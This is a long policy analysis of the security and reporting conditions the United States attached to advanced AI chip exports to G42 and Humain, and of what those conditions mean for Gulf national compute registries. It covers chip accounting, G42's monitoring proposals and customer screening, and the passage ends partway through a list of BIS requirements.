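# US conditions on AI chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and their effect on national compute registries

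## Export licences, chip accounting and the Gulf data centres

The United States controls exports of the chips used to train and run large AI models. In November 2025 it let G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia buy tens of thousands of the most advanced chips. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies must meet security and reporting requirements, and US officials will keep monitoring their compliance. In July 2026 the United States let G42 and some other named recipients in the UAE buy such chips without a licence.

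If the US already requires reports on the chips it allows into the Gulf, does the country hosting the data centres still need its own registry? A government that wants to regulate the training of large models, or make commitments to other governments about it, has to know how much computing capacity is on its territory and who controls it. The US reports may give the host government that information, or they may give it only to Washington. They might also make a Gulf government less inclined to build its own registry, or give it a system to copy.

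The Commerce Department has not published the requirements, so outsiders know them mainly from what officials and the companies have said. In a January 2026 memo, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the announced terms a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish the requirements.

### Chips, clusters and megawatts

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running AI models. US export rules control the more powerful ones as "advanced computing items", which this section calls "advanced AI chips". "Compute" means the processing capacity these chips supply. The Gulf deals usually use Nvidia's GB300 as the reference chip.

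A single chip is of little use for training a large model, so operators mount chips in servers, stack the servers in racks and wire thousands of chips into a cluster that works as one machine. A data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools the cluster, though a cluster can span more than one building. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a November 2026 US rule uses the term "linked data centers" for sites that together share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

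The industry tends to measure data centres by their electricity supply. Soliman's memo estimates that one gigawatt supports roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, the 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for each company would need about 70 megawatts. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, puts the campus that G42 and US companies are building in Abu Dhabi at 5 gigawatts, which would support about 2.5 million chips.

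The conversion from power to chips is imprecise, though. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Humain announced an expansion of up to 84 megawatts, which it estimated at about 27,000 chips. Soliman's ratio would give 42,000, over 50% more. Newer chips draw more power each, and planners differ on how much of a site's supply they count, which probably explains much of the gap. Estimating a country's stock of chips from its electricity use would produce errors of this size, so someone has to count the chips themselves.

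### US legal reach after export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls US exports of civilian goods and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Under BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, a licence covers only the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described, and BIS can narrow it further by adding conditions, which are duties specific to that licence. The applicant must tell the end user, the party that finally receives and uses the goods, which conditions apply to it. BIS grants the licence based on what the applicant wrote, so the US record of a chip begins with the seller's description of where the chip is going and why.

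After a sale, exporters must report licensed shipments in the Automated Export System, a US government database, and keep their own records for five years. BIS kept both requirements when it relaxed the rules for the UAE in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

A US-origin item stays under the EAR after export, however many times its owners resell it, according to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*. Re-exports and in-country transfers can therefore require new permission. A re-export takes the item from one foreign country to another, such as from the UAE to Malaysia. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. If G42 sold a server to another firm in the UAE, that would be a transfer.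 On the wording of the definition, putting a chip to a different end use would also be a transfer, even if the chip never left its rack.

Factories outside the United States, chiefly in Taiwan, make most advanced AI chips. BIS can still control exports of these chips because it claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of US technology or software. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this provision for advanced chips when it revised the rules in November 2026. A company that breaks the re-export rules risks civil penalties and the loss of its eligibility to receive US exports. Losing eligibility is likely the greater threat to a buyer planning several gigawatts of Nvidia hardware.

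However, jurisdiction over chips does not guarantee knowledge of where they go or who uses them, because a licensing requirement creates a record only when someone applies. Diversion, the movement of chips or of access to them to a party or use that the exporting state did not allow, does not show up in a licensing file unless someone investigates. BIS does keep an Export Control Officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities.

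A customer can also gain remote access to chips by renting them over a network, while the hardware stays where it is. This is ordinary business in the Gulf. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that the US chipmaker AMD, the network company Cisco and Humain announced in August 2026 that AMD-based systems in Saudi Arabia were serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond".

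### What it takes to account for chips

Keeping account of chips begins with a list of units, each with its serial number. For every unit the list gives the location, the holder and the use. The keeper then records each change with its date: arrivals, moves, sales, repairs, failures, scrapping. If the record is complete, the books predict what is on the floor:

closing stock = opening stock + arrivals − removals

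Suppose a company starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 15,000 and scraps 500. It should hold 34,500. If an inspector reads the serial numbers and finds 34,300, the company has to explain the missing 200. The inspector must come from outside the company, because the company's own check would only repeat its claim. It is harder to verify how chips are used than where they are, because the label on a server doesn't show who has rented it.

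Three kinds of record could hold this information, and people easily confuse them.

A company's asset list is usually the most detailed record of chips. Operators need one to run and insure their equipment. It covers only that company's chips, and the company decides what goes in it and who sees it, unless a law or contract gives someone else a say.

In exporter-side accounting, a supplier state requires companies to keep records of the chips it has allowed to be exported, and its officials check them. These records, known as the exporter's file, may include much more than shipping papers. G42, for example, is piloting a "common operating picture", a monitoring system meant to show US officials where its American chips are and who uses them. The supplier state is concerned only with goods it controls, so a Chinese-made chip in Riyadh would fall outside the US file. The host state has no automatic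 right to read that file.

A national compute registry belongs to the host state. It records the location and owner of the AI chips on that state's territory, and any changes, regardless of who made the chips or how they arrived. Domestic law gives the registrar power to demand reports from American tenants and local companies alike, and to check those reports. The state does not gain this power by receiving a copy of someone else's asset list or a courtesy briefing from the US government.

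A compute registry can be less reliable in the Gulf because the state may be checking its own company's chips. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, so if a Saudi ministry checked Humain's chips, one part of the state would be auditing another. Unless the ministry was truly independent, this would only formally meet the requirement that someone other than the holder check the chips.

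Nuclear safeguards deal with the same difficulty by adding an outside inspector. Under a standard safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state runs a system of accounting and control, in which each plant declares its nuclear material and every change in it to a national authority. The authority reports these accounts to the IAEA, whose inspectors visit the plants, make their own counts and measurements, and compare them with the accounts. A country that sold the reactor or the fuel may attach its own conditions, but the host state keeps the accounts. The UAE's embassy in Washington cites the country's civil nuclear programme and its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States as reasons to trust it with AI chips, though no international body inspects chips in this way.

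### The companies and the campus

- G42 is Abu Dhabi's AI holding company, in the description of Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, and the main Emirati buyer of US chips.
- Core42 is G42's cloud computing business. BIS lists it separately from its parent among the approved UAE recipients.
- Humain is the Saudi counterpart, launched in May 2025. Its partners include Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and xAI, and it is preparing for a possible share listing, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).
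- MGX is a state-backed Emirati investment firm. BIS left it off the list of approved recipients but stated in the Federal Register that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the firm.
- Microsoft is G42's longest-standing large US partner in these arrangements and may itself receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the same permission, as do six other US companies.
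- The UAE-US AI Campus is the 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The embassy gives 2026 as the date for its first 500 megawatts.

### From the first licence requirements to December 2026

- August 2023: Nvidia disclosed that US officials had told it to obtain licences for some of its A100 and H100 chips bound for certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East. The filing, dated 28 August, did not identify the countries, as Arab News reported in *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*.
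- October and November 2023: BIS published a broader set of chip controls. On 21 November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described licence requirements for some chips and advance notification for others on shipments to China and parts of the Middle East, Fortune (2023) reported.
- April 2024: Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership. With it came an assurance agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments, that covers cybersecurity, export controls and data protection.
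- January to May 2025: BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme. In the same month the US and UAE governments unveiled their AI partnership and the Abu Dhabi campus.
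- 19 November 2025: the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each.
- May 2026: the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country, about six months after the approval.
- 10 July 2026: BIS raised the UAE's export status and let the Emirati government, G42, Core42 and eight US companies receive advanced AI chips there without licences. Other companies in the UAE still need one, unless BIS adds them to the list. Saudi Arabia got no such change.
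- 22 October 2026: Humain announced its 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia. Of this, 50 megawatts will serve a US customer that it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: a BIS rule on remote access took effect. Sellers now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre supplying significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. BIS presented it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop buyers from getting round the shipment controls through third countries. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, which runs to mid-February 2027. In December 2026 BIS was still taking public comments on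 the rule.

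## What the United States required of G42 before July 2026

In October 2023, BIS extended its controls on advanced AI chips to the countries in its group D:4, which it lists because of concerns about missile technology (BIS, Federal Register, 2024). The UAE belonged to that group until July 2026. Between those dates, a seller generally needed US permission to send such chips to G42, and the US government could set conditions for granting it. Those conditions were set out in a contract between two companies, two published regulations, an agreement between governments and several unpublished licences.

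### The Microsoft-G42 contract

The contract, called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, came first and accompanied Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024. Despite its name, the agreement is between two private companies, and Microsoft describes it as binding. Both companies promised to meet or exceed US standards for securing their sites and networks, protecting data, controlling exports and technology transfers, and using AI responsibly. They also promised to verify their customers' identities. While drafting the agreement, Microsoft consulted the two governments, as well as Republicans and Democrats in both houses of Congress, and changed the text in response.

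Microsoft's public summary lists the topics these duties cover, but not what G42 has to record, how often anyone checks, or what happens after a breach. Microsoft says it built its compliance system on "industry best practices and auditing standards" but does not say who audits whom.

Microsoft's summary mentions neither a duty on G42 to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, nor a right for Microsoft to audit G42. Either term would matter a good deal. Without a right to audit, Microsoft depends on what G42 reports. Even if it has that right, Microsoft owns shares in G42, so it has a reason to want G42 to comply but also a reason not to find anything that would lose both companies their licences.

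The worry about Huawei comes from how G42 built its business. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report that relies largely on press accounts, describes G42's infrastructure as built through partnerships with Chinese companies, including Huawei. It adds that G42 allegedly committed to sell its Chinese holdings to gain access to US technology, then reportedly moved them to a new investment firm. Even a genuine sale of those holdings would not remove any Chinese equipment from G42's data centres.

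The US government had no direct claim on G42 under a contract like this. Its leverage was presumably indirect, because Microsoft needed licences to bring chips into the UAE and BIS could refuse them.

### What BIS asked for in published rules

Over the next nine months BIS published two regulations that show in detail what it wanted from data centres abroad. Under both, an operator that accepted vetting and regular reporting could receive chips without a separate licence for each sale. Operators had to apply to take part, so neither regulation bound G42 by itself.

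The Data Center Validated End User programme took effect on 2 October 2024. BIS already ran a validated end-user programme for companies in China and India, and the new one was open to data centres in most countries where advanced AI chips needed a licence. BIS expected about ten applications.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept this programme but split it into two categories. According to an analysis on JD Supra, companies headquartered in listed countries could become "universal" validated end users and build data centres in most of the world. Companies headquartered elsewhere, except in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo such as China, could become "national" validated end users. G42 would have been in the national category.

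**Security.** In 2024 BIS asked applicants to describe the physical security at each site, staff access, cybersecurity, logging and plans for handling incidents. In January 2025 it prescribed specific protections. Data centres had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for cloud services the US government buys, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server areas could have no windows. Operators needed a round-the-clock guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system, with a 15-minute response time, as well as hardware and software to detect tampering and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. They also had to keep a chain of custody during shipping, take an inventory on arrival and report any theft or loss within 30 days.

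**Chinese equipment.** The 2024 application had to include a plan for keeping Chinese equipment and vendors out of the data centre. BIS went further in its January 2025 rule, which required operators seeking validated status to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies in Macau or the embargoed countries. They also had to end any dependence on equipment that the US communications regulator lists as a security risk, including Huawei's. These requirements were separate from any terms on Chinese equipment in the Microsoft contract.

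**Customers and uses.** Under the 2024 rule, an applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented it, and explain how much compute each type of use needed. BIS could then cap the compute the applicant supplied to entities or countries of concern. The 2025 rule barred uses such as unlawful surveillance and censorship. Validated operators also needed US authorisation to train the most advanced class of AI models covered by the rule anywhere outside the listed countries, including in Abu Dhabi. They could run such models there without authorisation, and could fine-tune them if this took no more than 25% of the original training operations. An operator could hardly obey that limit without knowing what its customers were computing. A government would need the same information to regulate large training runs.

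The 2024 Federal Register text required a report to BIS every January and July covering the current inventory of chips received under the programme, when they arrived and who received them, how the operator was using its compute, and a list of customers with what each one used. The 2025 rule required a fuller count. Each February and August, the operator had to give BIS and other US agencies a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" for itself, its parents and its subsidiaries. This covered chips purchased, re-exported, transferred and installed, and chips no longer in place because of loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. These are nearly all the entries needed to calculate a closing stock from an opening one. The accounting did not include customer names, though operators had to log usage and hand over records on request.

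Read literally, the 2025 report's clause on installed chips leaves out every country that is not on the list of favoured countries, including the UAE. The next clause, on total compute, covers those countries, so the omission was probably a drafting error.

BIS wanted accounts for whole corporate groups partly because it also limited how much of their compute they could place in certain countries. A universal end user from one of the listed countries could put no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any single unlisted country. To check that, BIS had to know how much computing power the company had worldwide.

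**On-site reviews.** Applicants under the 2024 rule had to agree to visits by US officials, who could inspect the records behind the half-yearly reports. The 2025 rule required operators to keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits of records and facilities. An operator that failed to comply could lose its status, and BIS could deny it chips or licences.

BIS was inconsistent about whether the host government had to give assurances. In its introduction to the 2024 rule, it wrote that an applicant's national government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments to give assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. The rule's binding text has no such requirement; officials are to consider the country's export controls and its support for multilateral control regimes. In its press release, BIS wrote only that the programme "may include" assurances by the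 host government. The 2025 rule settled the matter for companies like G42. A national validated end user needed an arrangement between its government and the United States, and could lose its status if either government withdrew.

Neither rule entitled the host government to a copy of the reports or required it to keep its own count. The UAE would have vouched for G42, which would have reported to the US government.

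The conditions in the 2024 rule also depended on the licence requirement. If the United States stopped requiring a licence for a type of chip at a given data centre, the conditions on chips already delivered would lapse, although BIS could still review records of the earlier shipments. An account of chips that relies on a licence requirement can therefore end while the chips are still running if the supplier relaxes its export policy.

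The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect because Commerce abandoned enforcement before most of the rule's duties were due to start. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had not formally rescinded the rule and that its text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule.

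G42 still needed licences after May 2025. BIS explains in the July 2026 Federal Register notice that it kept enforcing the licence requirement for certain country groups, including D:4.

The two published rules are weak evidence of G42's later terms. The administration that approved G42's chips had called the Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and it may have kept the security standards, the chip accounting, both or neither.

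### The May 2025 agreement between governments

President Trump began a tour of the Gulf on the day Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The agreement he and the UAE unveiled in Abu Dhabi that week dealt directly with G42's chips. Public information about the agreement comes mainly from officials. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) lists two investments, the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026, and Emirati spending on digital infrastructure in the United States. The UAE had already pledged in March to spend $1.4 trillion in the US, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*.

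The UAE's main security promise was a "Regulated Technology Environment" (RTE), a set of rules for Emirati organisations that acquire controlled US technology. Al Otaiba described physical and cybersecurity protocols, regular audits, third-party validation, and "active oversight by both nations' governments".

Those last words are the clearest public sign from this period that UAE officials might look at the records themselves. Al Otaiba did not say which Emirati agency would oversee this, what it could demand from an American tenant of the campus, or whether it would see the same data as Washington. If the agency saw all the data and could compel answers, the UAE would already have part of a registry, but it would have much less if the agency only attended occasional review meetings.

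The United States' promises are harder to establish. In the July 2026 notice, BIS describes the agreement in one sentence, as a technology cooperation deal covering AI and semiconductors, and presents licence-free access as consistent with it. That suggests easier access to chips was part of the agreement from the start.

Al Otaiba did not say how many chips were involved. The best-known figure comes from a Reuters report, cited by Senate Banking Democrats, of a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20%, or 100,000, going to G42. Over the planned five years, that would total 2.5 million chips, which is what the campus could hold at Soliman's ratio of chips to power. This match makes the figure believable as a plan, but it does not show that Washington committed to it. In June 2025, Reuters was still reporting that the campus deal was far from final.

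If the split was roughly right, reporting duties on G42's own allocation would have covered only about a fifth of the chips entering the country, so the UAE could not have worked out its national total from G42's records alone.

### Microsoft's own licences

Microsoft owns some of the other chips and has been more open about quantities than either government. It built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, using a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as GB300s.

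Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reported that the new licences nearly tripled the computing power available to Microsoft in the UAE. But by Microsoft's own numbers, the new allowance is 2.8 times the earlier stock, so the total will be 3.8 times what it was if Microsoft ships the full allowance and keeps the older chips running.

These licences bound Microsoft, which says the earlier ones came with strong conditions on cybersecurity, national security and other technology matters, and that the September licences were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Microsoft has not published the conditions, so outsiders cannot tell what the US government updated.

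The published quantities are also hard to use. Microsoft reports its stock in equivalents of the A100, a chip from 2020, while the Commerce Department set G42's limit in equivalents of the GB300. Neither published the conversion it used, so anyone adding Microsoft's stock to G42's allowance has to assume one. Equivalents are a reasonable way to cap computing power, but an inspector checking serial numbers needs to know how many physical chips of each kind there are.

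### The November 2025 approval for G42

The Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 on 19 November 2025, on the same publicly stated terms as those for Humain in Saudi Arabia. Under the four-paragraph announcement, G42 may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the reported May plan. The approval depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department said that BIS "is engaging" with the companies about these requirements and will monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported the same points from an emailed statement and no further terms.

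The department did not disclose:

- what G42 must report, how often, and whether it lists individual chips or only totals
- whether G42 must name its cloud customers, and which customers it must refuse
- whether US officials may inspect the data centres, and at what notice
- which security standard applies
- whether any UAE authority receives the reports
- what happens if G42 breaks a condition
- when the chips would be delivered.

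The phrase "is engaging" suggests that some of this was still under discussion when the department announced it. The next day, G42 (2025) made the arrangement sound more settled. It announced in a press release that the RTE would govern the chips, and described the RTE as a framework that G42 had pioneered and that was approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Both accounts could be true if BIS had accepted the framework in outline and was still working on details. But the department's statement does not mention the RTE, and G42 did not identify the guidelines, so G42 is the only public source for the claim that BIS approved the framework.

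G42 wrote many of the rules it has to follow. In February 2026 it announced a second set of standards, the "Assurance Compute Framework", as part of Pax Silica, a State Department programme to secure the AI supply chain. Senate Banking Democrats object that this lets G42 define standards to suit its own future chip purchases. The objection has some merit, but an operator usually knows its own systems best, and a company's draft can become a demanding rule if the government that approves it is willing to say no. Outsiders have neither G42's draft nor the final conditions, so they cannot compare the two to judge whether BIS was willing to do so.

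More seriously, the same report raises the possibility that favourable decisions for the UAE, including the chip approval, were part of an exchange. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, reportedly backed a half-billion-dollar investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the 2025 inauguration. The Democrats offer no evidence about the licence terms. Publishing the terms would show whether the department asked G42 for less than BIS had asked of data centres in 2024 and 2025, but it would not settle why the department approved the sale.

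In the Middle East Institute memo, Soliman argues for publishing the requirements mainly on commercial grounds. Chipmakers and data-centre operators would know what they had to build, all trusted partners would work to the same protocols, and other countries could adopt the model. He also asks for a fixed timeline between approval and delivery, because newer generations soon overtake advanced chips. Publication could help an Emirati ministry that wanted its own registry, though he does not discuss this. The ministry could see what G42 was already recording and ask for the same data in the same format, instead of making the company count everything twice.

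The delay he was worried about lasted around six months, and the first chips were in the UAE by May 2026. About two months later, BIS let G42 buy such chips without a licence, so there had been little time to see how well the November conditions worked on delivered hardware.

In the table, "not disclosed" means that neither the companies nor the two governments have identified the recipient in the statements described above.

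| Instrument | Duty | Who receives the reports | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, April 2024 | Microsoft and G42 must meet US standards on security, export controls, data protection and customer checks | Not disclosed | Text unpublished; Microsoft has summarised it |
| Data Center Validated End User programme, October 2024 | Approved operators report chips, uses and customers twice a year and accept on-site reviews | BIS | Rule public; BIS sets each operator's conditions by letter |
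| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Approved operators account for chips twice a year, meet fixed security standards and accept audits | BIS and other US agencies | Public; unenforced since May 2025 |
| US-UAE agreement, May 2025 | Approved UAE organisations follow the RTE, with audits and oversight by both governments | Not disclosed | Known from officials' summaries |
| Microsoft's UAE licences, to September 2025 | Microsoft must meet cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions | Not disclosed | Conditions secret; Microsoft has published quantities |
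| Approval for G42, November 2025 | G42 must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | Not disclosed; BIS monitors compliance | Conditions secret; Commerce has published the ceiling |

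## How chips and cloud customers are monitored at G42

Because the licence terms are secret, G42's announcements are the fullest public account of how it safeguards American chips. They describe a set of security rules called the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), which was in use by March 2026, and a monitoring system called the common operating picture (COP), which may still be a pilot.

### Security rules in the data centres

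In February 2026 G42 listed the main controls in the RTE. The company restricts who can enter the server rooms and who can log in to the machines, screens its staff, and continuously monitors and logs activity. It also keeps the controlled systems separate, presumably so that a customer cleared only for ordinary cloud services cannot reach them.

G42 aligned these controls with US cybersecurity standards, including the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. FedRAMP High, which the AI Diffusion Rule would have required, is a fixed selection from the same catalogue. Following the principles commits G42 to much less, because it can leave out individual controls and nobody has to certify the result. One control in the catalogue, an up-to-date inventory of a system's components, would be directly useful to a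 registry, but G42 has not published which controls it adopted.

The UAE's ambassador had promised audits and third-party validation, but G42's February announcement mentions only "auditability" and names no auditor, schedule or passing standard. Even a good security audit may not show how many chips G42 has, because auditors usually check samples to test whether procedures work.

G42's account of who approved the RTE has shifted. In November 2025 it described the framework as approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. By February 2026 it said the framework had been "developed in close coordination with, and under the guidance of" the US and UAE governments. The closest thing to US confirmation is a State Department release about a meeting between the two governments on 26 March 2026, reproduced in UAE Preferred, a newsletter on UAE-US business. According to the release, US officials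 acknowledged G42's progress on its "already operational" RTE and its efforts to enhance it in line with "jointly agreed security and governance requirements", and both governments regarded the RTE as a "gold-standard" framework.

So the two governments had agreed on requirements by then, and G42 was still working on at least some of them. The State Department did not write that BIS had approved the framework or found G42 compliant. The Emirati investment minister, Mohamed Al Suwaidi, co-chaired the meeting, which shows political backing for the RTE but is poor evidence that an Emirati regulator inspects G42's data centres.

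### Four accounts of the common operating picture

"Common operating picture" is a military term for a display that gives several commands the same information. G42's version is supposed to verify where its US-made chips are and who physically controls them, and to show how they are deployed and for what authorised use. It is also supposed to include safeguards that match US export controls and give regulators a channel to the company. G42 has offered the design as a blueprint for other members of Pax Silica.

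The announcement does not explain how any of the checks would work or which regulators would use the channel. It also does not specify whether officials would get a live feed, which they could query about a server picked at random, or a report whose contents G42 would choose.

Accounts of the system's status conflict:

- November 2025: licensing "builds on a common operating picture", according to G42's release on the chip approval, which Presight, a company in the G42 group, also published.
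- February 2026: G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" the framework that contains the COP.
- April 2026: the State Department wrote that G42 and its US partners "are exploring" a COP as an additional mechanism within the RTE. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quoted the same words.
- July 2026 or later: the UAE Embassy described G42 as "piloting" a COP that gives US partners real-time visibility.

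The November release may have used the phrase loosely, to mean a shared understanding between the governments. If it did not, G42 announced in February that it would build something that its licence already depended on. The embassy's account appears to be the latest, because the same page mentions the UAE's change of export status in July 2026, though the passage itself may be older. The embassy gives no start date, number of chips or results, and it misdates a February 2026 congressional hearing to 2025. The safest reading is that G42 was running a pilot of unknown size by the second half of 2026. No public evidence shows that the pilot covers all of G42's chips or that BIS relies on it.

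### Locating a chip

G42 has not said which methods it uses, so its promises can only be tested against the standard ones.

In one method, the manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in each chip and keeps a matching public key. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the verifier tests the signature with the public key. The number is new each time, so the operator cannot replay an old answer. A valid signature proves that the chip was switched on and reachable at that moment, unless someone has extracted its key.

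The signature alone does not show where the chip is or who is using it. A chip that does not respond may be broken, in storage or in another country. The verifier therefore needs a full list of serial numbers and a rule for chips that do not respond, such as a visit after a week without a response.

Timing the reply can limit how far away the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light:

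maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Abu Dhabi sends a chip a request over fibre and receives a signed reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. That rules out China, but not Dubai, Doha or the nearest part of the Iranian coast. Network equipment and the chip's own calculations take up some of that time, so the chip is probably closer. An operator can add delay to make a chip look more distant, but it cannot get a reply from China in 4 milliseconds. The operator could still cheat by extracting the chip's key and putting it in a machine near the server, or by secretly moving the server.

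Servers in several cities can narrow down a chip's location. Placing it in a particular building would require timing accurate to about a microsecond, and the chip may take longer than that to compute its signature. Knowing the country may be enough for an American official worried about smuggling to China. A registrar also needs to know the site and the holder, and the test would not detect that G42 had handed a chip to another company across the street.

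A timed reply doesn't prove physical control either. To prove that, G42 would need tamper-evident seals, cameras, entry records and outside inspectors to compare serial numbers with the list.

### Recording what the chips do

A data centre can keep signed logs to show that the use of its chips was authorised. When a customer starts a job, the management software records the account, the chips and the time, perhaps with a digital fingerprint of the program. It adds a fingerprint of the previous entry and signs the new one, so if an old entry is changed or deleted, the fingerprints no longer match. Someone outside G42 must regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint, because otherwise the company could rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

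This makes it hard to alter a log after the fact, but it does not prove that the software recorded every job. An inspector could test for gaps by comparing the logged hours with the hours available. For 35,000 chips over a 30-day month, that is:

35,000 × 24 × 30 = 25.2 million chip-hours

If the logs show 24 million chip-hours, the chips were either idle for the other 1.2 million or doing unrecorded work. The gap equals nearly 1,700 chips running all month, enough for a substantial training run. Electricity readings would help show which, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones, but the inspector would need them from a meter that G42 does not control.

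The UAE Embassy claims much more for the COP, stating that every "token" and workload on the cluster "is tracked using advanced cryptography". A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a short word or part of one. If G42 runs a model and sells its answers, it can easily count tokens, since cloud companies often bill by the token. It could sign those counts and show them to officials.

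Counting tokens is harder when a customer rents the chips and runs its own software. G42 can see that the chips are busy, but it cannot count the tokens unless the customer's software reports them or G42 gains access to the customer's work. An American AI company would probably resist giving G42 that access. Some work, such as simulating the weather, involves no tokens. In computer security, "token" can also mean a digital credential, and it is unclear which meaning G42 intended by "token-level tracking".

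Taken literally, then, the embassy's claim is not credible for a general-purpose cluster, at least without much more access to customers' software than anyone has described. It also goes further than G42, which said in February only that it "intends to deploy" the tracking. A system still in a pilot is unlikely to cover every workload. Token counts could still help identify a small consultancy that consumes as much as a national bank, but not who was behind the consultancy or what it was doing with the answers.

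### Screening cloud customers

The operator has to start with company documents to find out who is behind an account. It confirms that the customer exists, traces its owners up to the ultimate parent, and checks all the names against sanctions and export-control lists. It then asks what the customer wants the compute for and monitors whether later use matches the answer. G42 has not published its procedure, though US rules determine much of what the company has to find out.

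The ultimate parent matters because BIS looks beyond where a company is registered. If a firm in Dubai belongs to a group headquartered in Beijing, the controls on advanced chips for Chinese companies apply to it too. BIS confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). D:5 is the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement dates from November 2023 and remained in force after the AI Diffusion Rule was abandoned. G42 may therefore have to treat a customer with genuine Emirati papers as Chinese, and holding companies in places with secret shareholder registers can make the Chinese parent hard to discover.

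Resellers make it harder for G42 to monitor who uses its chips. A reseller might rent a thousand chips from G42 and sublet them in small lots to customers G42 has no contact with. In its logs, G42 would see one account with valid papers and steady use. To identify the reseller's customers, G42 would need a contract that lets it demand the customer list and check it.

Some screening also happens between governments. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that the UAE "has worked to address" American concerns about transactions involving China (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). This screening can stop a bad deal only if Washington already knows about it.

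For an idea of what BIS might ask of G42, the best recent example is a rule on chips for China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, set terms for considering sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to users in China and Macau. It does not apply to the Gulf. The seller has to give BIS:

- a description of how the receiving company checks its customers and keeps out prohibited remote users, such as military ones
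- a list of intended remote users located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there
- a description of the receiving company's physical security
- confirmation that a cloud provider will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a trained model) to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

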